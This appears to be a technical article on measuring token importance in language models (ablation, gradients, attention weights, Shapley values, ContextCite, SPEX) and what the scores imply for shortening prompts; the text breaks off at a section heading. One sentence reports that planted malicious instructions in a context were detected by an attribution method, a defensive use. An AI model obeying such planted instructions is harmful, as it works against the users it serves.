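# Measuring which tokens matter to a language model: ablation, gradients and attention weights, and what they imply for shortening text

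## What token importance means and what to fix before measuring it

A language model takes in text and computes, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Some input tokens affect these probabilities more than others. Deleting "please" from a request usually changes little, while deleting "not" can reverse the answer. Researchers give each input token an importance score, a number that expresses how much the token influences a chosen output.

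Developers use the scores to trace an answer back to a passage, and to decide what to cut from a text that is too long or too expensive to process. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, dropped the low-scoring parts of a context before a model answered questions about it, and the answers improved. Whether a low score justifies cutting a token depends on what the score measures, which depends on several choices made before computing it.

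### From tokens to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the variant that generates text. The model first looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. The heads and the network add their results to each position's existing vector.

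An attention head multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for that token. To update position *i*, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position up to and including *i*, and divides by the square root of *d*, the length of the key vectors. The softmax function turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

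$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

*a<sub>ij</sub>* is the attention weight. If three tokens have scaled dot products of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so about two thirds of the mixture comes from the first token's value vector. The sum stops at *i* because the model must predict later tokens without seeing them. Another matrix maps the mixture back to the size of the running vector. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) still writes an attention head in this form, leaving aside normalization and the encoding of word order.

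After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix. This produces a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A second softmax converts the logits into next-token probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

### Ablation, gradients and attention weights

Ablation measures the effect of removing a token by running the model again without it and comparing the outputs. This takes a separate run for each token. If removing one word lowers the probability of the answer "no" from 0.8 to 0.3, the word's leave-one-out effect is 0.5.

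A gradient measures the rate at which the output changes when a token's embedding, a list of numbers, shifts very slightly. One backward pass through the network computes this rate for all input tokens. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a pass took 0.027 seconds on a single graphics card, against 0.069 seconds for the forward pass. A slightly shifted embedding usually corresponds to no actual word, so the gradient at best approximates the effect of removing the token.

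Attention weights show which tokens the model read from. Any ordinary run produces them without extra computation, but each head in each layer has its own weight for each pair of tokens, and heads differ in where they put high weight. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry gave a small model a football report and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head put high weight on the three distances that appeared in the answer, while two others put high weight on seemingly unrelated parts of the report. A weight also doesn't show how much information the value vector carries or what later layers do with it.

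### Choosing the target output

Importance scores describe how a chosen quantity, the target output, depends on the input. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, showed that the choice of target matters a great deal, using the unfinished sentence "Can you stop the dog from", which the older model GPT-2 continued with "barking". When the target is the logit of "barking", a gradient method typically gives the highest score to the last token, "from". That is reasonable because "from" calls for a verb in "-ing" here, but "crying" and "walking" also meet that requirement.

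Yin and Neubig therefore also took the difference between two logits as the target. The token that mattered was "dog" for predicting "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" for predicting "barking" rather than "walking". Subtracting one logit from the other cancels whatever affects both equally. If removing "from" lowered both logits by 4, their difference would stay the same and "from" would score zero. On a set of grammatical test sentences, scores for these differences identified the word that governs the grammar more reliably than scores for a single logit, which sometimes did no better than random numbers. Yin and Neubig judged the scores against their own expectation of which word ought to matter, so the test supports their choice of target more than it proves what the model used.

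The same thing happens in newer models. Liu and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 an instruction about how to behave and traced two of the words it predicted. The logit of "truthful" depended most on the input token "deceive", and the logit of "nice" depended most on "argue". They also scored tokens by their effect on the whole probability distribution and on the model's confidence. These scores are useful in translation, where many next words are acceptable and choosing a single target would be arbitrary.

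For a longer output, the usual target is the log-probability of the whole response, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), a method for tracing responses to their context, also allows a single statement as the target, with the earlier part of the response held fixed. Holding that part fixed matters when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. If the reasoning already contains a number from the prompt, the model can copy it from there, so removing the number from the prompt may barely change the probability of the final answer. The same number could rank highest if the target were the reasoning itself.

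A researcher who cares only about the final answer can score its first token or record whether the answer is right. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) scores the first token when an answer spans several. Recording only whether the answer is right discards information. If a cut lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.99 to 0.60, a model that always picks the most likely token still gives the same answer, although the log-probability has fallen by 0.5.

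### Choosing the unit and the sign

An importance score can apply to a token, a word, a sentence or a whole document. ContextCite mostly scores sentences. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) defend that choice in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, arguing that a token is ambiguous outside its sentence, whereas a sentence expresses a complete thought. Ablating sentences one by one also takes less compute than ablating tokens, because there are fewer of them. But a sentence score doesn't show which words inside the sentence could be removed, which is what a program for shortening text has to determine. Scoring single tokens is also difficult, because a long word may consist of several tokens, and removing one leaves a fragment that was rare in the model's training data.

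Scores also differ in whether they show the direction of a token's effect. An ablation score is positive if the token raises the target output and negative if it lowers it. The length of the gradient vector, a common gradient score, is never negative, so it doesn't show direction, as Yin and Neubig point out. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding gives a signed score. Attention weights are always positive, so they don't show direction either.

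The choice between signed and absolute scores matters for pruning. Suppose a contract contains a clause that counts against the model's answer and so has a negative score. A program that ranks by absolute size keeps the clause. A program that deletes the lowest signed scores removes it first, and the model becomes more confident in an answer that the full text made doubtful.

### Necessity and sufficiency

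A token is necessary to the extent that removing it from the full text weakens support for the target output, and sufficient to the extent that it supports that output on its own. Both definitions extend to sets of tokens, for which Sun and colleagues call the removal test comprehensiveness.

Text can be sufficient for a model's answer without being necessary for it. Suppose a prompt gives a door code in its first line and again in its last. Either copy is enough for the model to answer with the code, so removing only one changes nothing. A program that computed leave-one-out effects and deleted every token with an effect near zero would delete both copies and lose the code. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) reduces this problem by altering groups of tokens together and averaging a token's effect over the groups that contain it, with more weight on small groups.

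*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) puts sufficiency and necessity on one scale by dividing each by the total benefit of the context. Suppose a model answers 30 percent of questions correctly without any context, 80 percent with all of it, 75 percent with only the top-ranked passages and 70 percent with everything except those passages. The full context adds 50 points. The top passages alone add 45 of those points, a sufficiency of 0.9, while removing them loses 10, a necessity of 0.2. The remaining passages evidently contain much of the same information.

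This has been measured in recent commercial models. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, had eight Claude, GPT and Gemini configurations match clients to financial advisors and name the three client details that had most influenced the choice. They then changed one detail at a time to measure necessity, and blanked out all but one to measure sufficiency. The necessity and sufficiency rankings of the named details correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model. In a second task, rating prompts for risk, the range was 0.38 to 0.87. Each ranking covers just three items, so the individual correlations are coarse, but the rankings clearly agreed only in part.

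When a text is shortened, the remaining tokens must be sufficient on their own. Leave-one-out effects measure how necessary each token is. A pruning method built on these effects therefore assumes that necessity predicts sufficiency, and the door code example shows how that assumption fails.

### Influence, support and meaning

Importance scores are about influence. A token influences an output if the output would differ without it. People often take these scores as evidence that a passage supports a claim, meaning that the claim follows from the passage, or that a word carries meaning for a reader, who would understand less, or something different, without it.

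*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) separates sources that contributed to an output from sources that corroborate it. Corroboration does not depend on the model, since the same documents would support the same sentence if another model produced it. The contributing sources considered in that paper were training data, and Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues apply the distinction to text in the prompt. Their example is a model that misreads a fact in the prompt and writes something false. The misread passage influenced the statement, but nothing in the context supports it.

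A passage can also support an answer without influencing it. Trinh and colleagues give the example of software documentation that says df.append() works in version 1 of the pandas library. The passage supports an answer that says the same, but if the model learned the fact in training, removing the passage changes nothing, so the passage scores near zero. To see how much a model's existing knowledge affects the scores, they used four scoring methods to produce rankings for a base model and for a version fine-tuned to hold the same knowledge in its weights. For Llama 3 8B, the overlap between the two models' rankings was between 0.36 and 0.43, where 1 means identical.

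Trinh and colleagues count this instability as a failure because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues consider a near-zero score correct in such a case because it indicates that the model drew on its training. The low score is right as a measure of influence but wrong as a guide to which evidence to keep for someone checking the answer.

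Words can matter to a reader even when they have little influence on a model's answer and don't support it. For example, a model might be asked when the meeting takes place, given the sentence "The board moved the meeting to Thursday because the hall had flooded." The last five words have little influence on the answer and add no support for it, but without them a reader wouldn't know why the meeting moved.

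### Why ablation is not the truth by definition

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry define influence as the effect of removal, so ablation is correct by definition. That definition is a convention, and it doesn't specify what "removal" means. It could mean deleting a token, replacing it with another, or averaging over the tokens that might have been there, and these are different experiments. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses a method close to averaging. It compares the response's probability given the whole prompt with its probability without the token's information.

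A factor's measured importance depends on what replaces it. In the risk-rating task, Pawar and colleagues found a mean necessity of 0.706 for the top-named factor when they replaced it with a strongly contrasting alternative. When they substituted a different expression of the same kind of risk, the figure was 0.311, and the second and third factors scored about the same as the first. Sun and colleagues object more generally that a text with holes in it is unlike anything the model normally processes, so part of the measured effect may come from the holes themselves. They also object that there is usually no independent record of what the model relied on to check the result against. Ablation is still the most direct of the three methods, because it measures an actual change in the output.

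### What access each method needs

Gradients and attention weights require access to the model's internals, which in practice limits them to your own models and models with public weights. Ablation can work without that access, but its precision depends on what the model's interface returns.

| What the user can obtain | Ablation | Gradients | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Generate the answer again and count how often it changes | No | No |
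| Probabilities of the tokens the model generates | Compare the probabilities of a short answer, such as "yes" or "no" | No | No |
| Probabilities of any text the user supplies | Score the original response with and without the token | No | No |
| Weights and internal activations | All of the above | Yes | Yes |

Access to token probabilities has become less dependable. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Claude models never returned log-probabilities, that Gemini returned them at version 2.5 Pro but no longer did at 3.1 Pro, and that only the GPT family still provided them across several releases. Access also varies within the GPT family. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message indicating that log-probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models.

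Ablation ideally compares the probability of the original response under the full and shortened prompts, even if the shortened prompt would lead the model to write something different. Probabilities for generated tokens alone are not enough for this. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) notes that some closed interfaces do not provide the probability of a chosen response. It instead asks a yes-or-no question and compares the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first generated token. The paper describes this as weaker than scoring the intended answer.

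When a model returns only text, importance has to be measured by counting replies. Pawar and colleagues submitted each altered input three times, so a factor with three valid replies could score only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Scores this coarse can identify a detail that decides the answer, but they cannot rank several hundred tokens, most of which never change the answer when removed one at a time.

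## Removing tokens and measuring the change

With the log-probability of the model's original response as the target output, computing leave-one-out effects takes five steps:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and save its response.
2. Feed the prompt and the saved response back in together, read off the probability of each response token given everything before it, and add up the logarithms.
3. Take one token out of the prompt and repeat step 2 with the same response.
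4. Subtract the second total from the first.
5. Put the token back and move on to the next one.

Let *x* be the prompt, *x*<sub>∖*i*</sub> the prompt without token *i*, and *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>*m*</sub> the tokens of the response *R*. The leave-one-out effect, in the log-probability form that *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) also uses, is

$$\Delta_i = \log p(R \mid x) - \log p(R \mid x_{\setminus i}), \qquad \log p(R \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(r_t \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

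Suppose a response has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 under the full prompt and 0.9 and 0.2 after the removal. The log probabilities sum to −0.33 before the removal and −1.71 after it, so the effect is about 1.39. The response has become e<sup>−1.39</sup> times, or about a quarter, as probable.

The changes in log-probability add up over a response, so totals are hard to compare across responses of different lengths. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, therefore divided the total by the number of response tokens. They also ignored the sign, because they were looking for any word that steers a response, including words that the model calls irrelevant. They named the influence of such words phantom context influence. They examined words whose removal changed the average by at least 0.1. Over 50 response tokens, that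 adds up to 5, which makes the response about 150 times more or less probable.

### Ways to take a token out

Deleting the token is the simplest choice, and it matches what happens when someone shortens a text. But it also moves every later token up one position, and Jiang and colleagues point out that this shift can itself affect the result, because transformers encode word order. Deleting single words also leaves ungrammatical sentences, such as "The board moved meeting to Thursday", which are rare in training text. Deleting whole sentences, as ContextCite does, mostly preserves the grammar, though it can leave a "she" or a "therefore" with nothing to refer to.

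Replacing the token with padding, a mask token or a neutral word keeps the other tokens in place, but the replacement can also affect the output. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) replaced words with the string "UNKWORDS" when testing Llama 3.1 8B on medical questions. A prompt full of "UNKWORDS" is unlike ordinary text, and such inputs can push a model toward particular answers regardless of the remaining words. The paper illustrates this missingness bias with an image classifier that correctly detected a brain tumor but switched to "healthy" when parts of the scan that didn't contain the tumor were blacked out.

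To measure the bias, they compare how often a model gives each answer on intact and on ablated inputs. If a model chooses A and B equally often on intact inputs but chooses A 80 percent of the time on ablated ones, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. Without bias it would be 0. They then fit a linear correction to the model's output logits so that its predictions on ablated inputs better match those on intact ones. The correction requires no retraining and reduced the bias on medical questions as well as scans, but it requires a fixed list of possible answers, which an open-ended response doesn't have.

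Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that for a given trained model, the replacement clearly caused the drop, but the drop is hard to interpret when the altered input is unlike the training data. They imagine a model trained to rate the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word always produces the same input, a lone mask token, which never occurred in training. The output for that input depends largely on arbitrary things such as the random starting weights, and so does every importance score that uses it. People who read the scores, however, expect them to reflect what the model learned from its data.

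Hase and colleagues' remedy is to include inputs with most of their tokens removed in the training data. This lowered their text classifiers' accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets. They also compared five ways of removing tokens. Some produced less unusual inputs than others, but the choice of method mattered much less than the extra training. Only people who can retrain the model can use this remedy.

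A third option is to leave the token in the prompt but prevent the attention heads from reading it. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, do this by giving each token *j* a survival weight *s<sub>j</sub>*, which is 1 if the token stays and 0 if it goes:

$$o_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} s_j \exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})\, v_j}{\sum_{j \le i} s_j \exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

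A weight of 0 takes the token out of both sums, so the attention weights of the remaining tokens still add up to 1. If every head in every layer uses these weights, the result is the same as deleting the token while the others keep their original position numbers. This leaves a gap in the numbering, which ordinary training text doesn't have.

The last option is to set the token's stored key and value to zero. Unlike masking, this leaves the token with a share of the attention, because a key of zero gives a dot product of 0 and the exponential of 0 is 1. That share contributes nothing to the output, since the value vector is also zero. The table shows the effect of removing the first of three tokens whose scaled dot products are 2, 1 and 0.

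| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attention weights | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| First token masked | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| First token's key and value set to zero | 0.21, contributing nothing | 0.58 | 0.21 |

Zeroing therefore shrinks the head's output by about a fifth compared with masking. If the token's original dot product was negative, zeroing the key increases the token's share of attention. Jiang and colleagues also zero the key and value only after the model has read the prompt, so any information that has already passed from the word to later tokens remains.

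These differences don't always change the ranking. Jiang and colleagues used a procedure that selects one influential but dispensable word per question. It selected the same word on more than 90 percent of questions whether they deleted words or zeroed them. That result covers only the selected word, and both operations remove information without adding any. Results can differ much more when words are replaced, as they did in Pawar and colleagues' risk-rating task. Deletion is the most relevant test for shortening text because the model will later read a prompt with the words deleted.

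### Two copies of the same fact

Leave-one-out effects understate how much a fact matters when the prompt states it twice. Suppose two sentences in a prompt each give a door code, and the output scores 1 if the model gives the code and 0 if it doesn't. Each sentence has a leave-one-out effect of 0, because the model can still read the code in the other, but removing both lowers the score from 1 to 0.

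A similar effect occurs inside a single attention head. *From Token Importance to Conditional Removability* (2026), a study of pruning image tokens, starts from what deletion does to a head's output. If the head gave the deleted tokens a combined weight of *M*, the weights of the others grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *M*). The output *o* then changes by

$$o' - o = \frac{1}{1-M} \sum_{i \in S} a_i\,(o - v_i)$$

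where *S* is the set of deleted tokens. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.3 to each of two copies with a value of 1, and 0.4 to a token with a value of 0. Its output is 0.6. Deleting one copy lowers the output only to 0.43, because the other copy takes over part of the freed weight. Deleting both lowers it to 0. The joint drop of 0.6 is three and a half times the single drop of 0.17, so adding up single effects would greatly underestimate it.

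Shapley values, a concept from game theory, solve part of this problem. They score each sentence by its average contribution over all orders in which the sentences could enter the prompt. If the first door code sentence enters first, it raises the target from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. In the opposite order, the second sentence gets the full credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each sentence one half. In general, with *N* for the set of all *n* sentences and *f*(*S*) for the target output when only the sentences in *S* are present, the Shapley value is

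$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the sentences in *S* come before sentence *i*. The values always add up to the difference between the full prompt and the empty one, which here is 1.

But a Shapley value doesn't show whether a sentence is redundant. Suppose one sentence gives the first two digits of the code and the other gives the last two. The model needs both, so removing either lowers the score by 1. The Shapley values are again one half each, although only the first prompt can lose a sentence without harm. Repetition also dilutes the credit, so ten copies of a vital fact get 0.1 each. A program that cuts everything below 0.2 would delete them all. Deleting one copy at a time and rescoring the rest avoids this, because the last copy's leave-one-out effect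 rises to 1 once the others are gone.

Exact Shapley values also require many runs. Twenty sentences have 2<sup>20</sup> subsets, or about a million, and each additional sentence doubles the number. In practice, researchers estimate the values from a sample of subsets. The averages also include nearly empty prompts, where the problem of unusual inputs is worst.

### Random subsets and a linear surrogate

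ContextCite removes many sentences at once and then estimates the effect of each. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues draw random subsets of the sentences, giving each sentence a 50% chance of being kept, and record the probability of the original response for each subset. They then fit a surrogate model, a simple formula that predicts this probability by adding up one weight for each sentence present. The weights are the importance scores.

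The surrogate predicts the logit of the probability, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because a sum of weights can take any value while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. For a long response, whose probability is tiny, the logit is almost the same as the log-probability. With *y<sub>k</sub>* for the logit measured in run *k*, and *z<sub>kj</sub>* equal to 1 if sentence *j* was present and 0 if not, the fitting step looks for the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimize

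$$\sum_{k} \Bigl(y_k - b - \sum_j w_j z_{kj}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The first part penalizes wrong predictions. The second, called the LASSO penalty, penalizes every nonzero weight, so the fit uses few sentences unless more are needed to match the data. The number λ sets the strength of this penalty. The penalty lets the method work with fewer runs than sentences, provided that only a few sentences matter. In one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica with a context of 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough. Leave-one-out would have needed 99, one for each sentence and one for the full text. Two sentences accounted for most of the response's probability, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

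Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini on two question-answering datasets and one dataset of news summaries. They measured how far the response's probability fell without the top one, three or five sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. With 32 runs, ContextCite consistently matched or outperformed leave-one-out, attention, gradients and text similarity. Leave-one-out by definition finds the single sentence whose removal lowers the probability most, so ContextCite can do better only when several sentences are removed together. In another test, the researchers planted malicious instructions in the context, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95 percent of the time.

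For the door code example, a surrogate fitted to all four possible subsets without the penalty gives each copy a weight of one half, the same as its Shapley value. With more copies, the weight falls faster than the Shapley value. Each sentence has an even chance of staying, and a copy makes a difference only when all the others are removed. With ten copies, this happens in one of 512 cases, so each copy's weight is about 0.002, compared with a Shapley value of 0.1. Random-subset scores are therefore no safer than Shapley values for deciding whether to delete repeated material.

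A surrogate also describes only the prompt and response it was fitted to, so, as Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry note, every new example requires new ablations and a new fit. Their method, AT2, avoids this by learning once how much each head's attention weights should count.

### Shortcuts for leave-one-out

A prompt of *n* tokens needs *n* runs, plus one on the full text. For 10,000 tokens, that means 10,000 runs over almost 10,000 tokens each, or about 100 million token computations. Tracing each word of a reasoning chain to every earlier word takes even more computation, since the number of runs grows with the square of the chain's length. Jiang and colleagues consider that impractical for routine use, so their intervention scores each prompt word once, against the whole response.

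AttriBoT combines several shortcuts. The first reuses the keys and values of all tokens before the removed one, which don't change because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Removing token 9,000 of 10,000 requires recomputing only the last 1,000. This shortcut saves about half the arithmetic on average, and in practice it made the calculation 1.6 times faster. The scores stay the same apart from rounding errors.

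The other shortcuts are approximations. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel first remove whole paragraphs, keep the few with the largest effects, and score sentences only within those. This assumes that the effect of removing a paragraph is about the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the correlation between the two was 0.97. The assumption fails for repeated facts. If the same door code appears in two paragraphs, removing either one leaves the code in the other, so both score 0 and the procedure discards them before scoring any sentences.

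A large model can write the response, and a smaller one can then compute how much each removal lowers the response's probability. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, scores from smaller models in the same family correlated with the large model's own scores at 0.94 (8 billion parameters) and 0.88 (1 billion). The small model can also select passages for the large model to rescore. The ten passages that the 8-billion-parameter model scored highest included 85 percent of those with exceptionally large effects on the large model.

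Together, these shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times faster, so that scoring the context takes about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate the response. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel mainly tested whether the fast method finds the few sentences or paragraphs with the largest effects, which is the right test for tracing an answer to its source. Pruning depends more on distinguishing tokens with no effect from tokens with a small effect, and these tests provide little evidence of how well the method does that.

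### A cost that does not depend on prompt length

Liaw and colleagues published an algorithm in November 2026 that estimates all leave-one-out effects, with a number of evaluations that depends on the permitted error rather than on the length of the prompt. It uses the survival weights described earlier, but lets them vary continuously between 1 and 0, so that a token can fade out gradually. Let φ(*w*) be the target output when each token *i* has faded by an amount *w<sub>i</sub>*. The output after removing token *i* completely is then a Taylor series, with all derivatives taken at the full prompt:

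$$\phi(\text{token } i \text{ removed}) = \phi(0) + \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial w_i} + \frac{1}{2}\frac{\partial^2 \phi}{\partial w_i^2} + \frac{1}{6}\frac{\partial^3 \phi}{\partial w_i^3} + \cdots$$

The first correction is a gradient, which takes little computation, but the higher terms are harder to obtain. The second derivatives form an *n* × *n* matrix *H*, and only its diagonal matters here.

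The algorithm estimates the diagonal with random numbers. It draws a random number *g<sub>j</sub>* for each token *j* and computes the sum of *H<sub>ij</sub>g<sub>j</sub>* over all *j*. A single evaluation gives this sum for every token *i*. Multiplying the sum by *g<sub>i</sub>* gives *H<sub>ii</sub>g<sub>i</sub>*<sup>2</sup> plus terms that each contain a product of two independent random numbers. Over many draws, those terms average zero and *g<sub>i</sub>*<sup>2</sup> averages 1, so the average result is *H<sub>ii</sub>*. The algorithm estimates the higher derivatives the same way, except that the random numbers must be complex. It discards the most extreme draws and averages the rest. It also estimates which tokens have the least certain results and removes those tokens one by one to measure their effects exactly.

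For a permitted error ε, the number of evaluations grows in proportion to

$$\min\left\{n,\ \frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

so halving the error slightly more than doubles the work, while a longer prompt eventually adds no evaluations. Each evaluation takes longer than an ordinary run, because it also computes derivatives, and it requires access to the model's weights.

The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability. For each order *r*, the algorithm's analysis combines all the series coefficients, including those for groups of tokens, into one overall size *T<sub>r</sub>*, the square root of the sum of their squares. Stability requires that

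$$T_r \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r} \quad \text{for every } B > 0 \text{ and every } r \ge 1$$

where α(*B*) doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. With *B* = 4, the overall size is at most α(4)/16 at order two and α(4)/64 at order three, so the influence of complicated combinations has to fade quickly. The actual error is up to ε times α(4), which makes the result less precise for a model with strong higher-order effects.

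Liaw and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound. Any method that learns about the model only through its outputs, gradients and directional derivatives needs at least on the order of this many evaluations to reach the same accuracy for all stable functions. For the functions used in the proof, finding the leave-one-out effects amounts to finding the diagonal of a hidden matrix from its products with chosen vectors. A method that uses the network's internal structure could still do better.

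These formulas leave out constant factors, which are large in the proof. With the proof's settings, achieving an error of 0.01 with a 1 percent chance of failure would require about 114,000 evaluations, so removing tokens one by one would take fewer evaluations for any prompt shorter than about 114,000 tokens. The proof's settings are probably far from the best possible, but it would take experiments to find out how many evaluations real prompts need.

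The only test so far is small. Liaw and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B twelve passages and asked what color a heated coating turns. One passage contained the answer, and the other eleven covered topics such as a fishing trip and a garden show. They measured the effect of the decisive passage exactly and estimated the effects of the rest with eight random draws, repeating the experiment 128 times. The estimated size of the coefficients fell over the four orders they examined, as stability requires, and the estimates varied less than those from an earlier technique with the same number of draws. The decisive passage stayed in place when they measured this decline, so the test doesn't show whether stability holds for the passage that matters most. They describe the experiments as "extremely minimal" and note that with twelve passages it may be faster to remove each one in turn.

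### Interactions between tokens

No method that gives each token a single number, including exact leave-one-out, can reveal that two sentences are copies of each other. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, although the combination makes the review positive. Masking "never" alone turns the review negative.

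SPEX assigns scores to groups of tokens as well as to single ones. It writes the target output as a sum with one coefficient *F*(*T*) for each possible group *T*:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

Here *S* is the set of tokens that remain, and each coefficient is added if an even number of the group's members are in *S* and subtracted if an odd number are. This is a Fourier transform for functions of on-off switches. In the door code example, where either sentence suffices, the coefficient for the pair is −1/4. If each sentence contains half of the code, it is +1/4. The sign therefore distinguishes sentences that duplicate each other from sentences that are both needed, while the Shapley values are one half in both cases.

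The number of groups makes this difficult, since a thousand words form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. Kang and colleagues rely on the observation that only a few groups have coefficients far from zero. They choose the masks using an error-correcting code, which is designed to recover a message from a noisy transmission, and then decode the model's outputs to find the important groups. On movie reviews and two question-answering datasets, the fitted formula predicted the effects of random masks up to 20 percent better than methods that score words or sentences separately. The method can fail if the outputs depend on many groups at once.

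They also used SPEX on a trick question about a runaway trolley that is heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini answered it wrongly 92 percent of the time. Shapley-based scores attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a combination of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

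SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 tokens or sentences. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this roughly tenfold by also using the fact that when a group of tokens matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. It fits a set of decision trees, which capture such patterns well, to the outputs for random masks, and then reads the group coefficients from the trees. Fitting the trees takes time, so the overall speedup was about three- to fivefold. The resulting formula predicted the model's outputs 15 to 25 percent better than a linear surrogate. The linear surrogate stopped improving with more runs, which suggests that its errors came from leaving out interactions rather than from too little data.

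Butler and colleagues established the regularity in small models that don't generate text, using 20 movie reviews and 20 captioned images. The better predictions with Llama 3 models on two question-answering datasets are indirect evidence that it also holds for larger models. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), a review of methods for explaining AI models, considers SPEX widely applicable but notes that its developers tested it on only a handful of datasets. The review also questions a comparison with human judgments on HotpotQA, where SPEX recovered more of the sentences people had marked as relevant than competing methods did. The annotators marked which sentences were needed but not how they combine, so the agreement supports SPEX's choice of sentences more than the interactions it found between them.

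## Using gradients to approximate removal

Gradients estimate the leave-one-out effects of all tokens from one forward pass and one backward pass. In the forward pass, the model computes the target output *f* from the embeddings, and the software stores the intermediate results. The backward pass applies the chain rule to each operation, from *f* back to the embeddings, to compute the derivative of *f* with respect to every number in every token's embedding. All tokens share the work done in the upper layers, so a longer prompt makes each pass take longer but doesn't require more passes.

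### From a list of derivatives to one score

An embedding contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, so each token *t* has an equally long gradient vector *g<sub>t</sub>*. The simplest way to reduce it to one score is to take its length, the gradient norm:

$$\|g_t\| = \sqrt{\sum_k g_{tk}^2}, \qquad g_{tk} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{tk}}$$

where *x<sub>tk</sub>* is the *k*-th number in the embedding of token *t*. Liu and colleagues, who developed Jacobian Scopes, prove what this length measures. If an embedding moves a very small distance ε, the output changes by at most ε times the gradient norm, and it changes by that much only if the embedding moves in the direction of the gradient. The gradient norm is therefore a worst case over all directions.

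Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products:

$$x_t \cdot g_t = \sum_k x_{tk}\, g_{tk}$$

Some implementations, including the one Liu and colleagues use for comparison, take the Euclidean norm of the products of the embedding and gradient components instead of their sum. If an embedding is (2, −1) and its gradient is (0.5, 1), the products are 1 and −1, so their sum is 0 but their norm is 1.41. The norm of the gradient alone is 1.12. Unlike either norm, the sum can be negative, and it lets opposite effects cancel, as they would if the token were removed.

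### The first term of the removal effect

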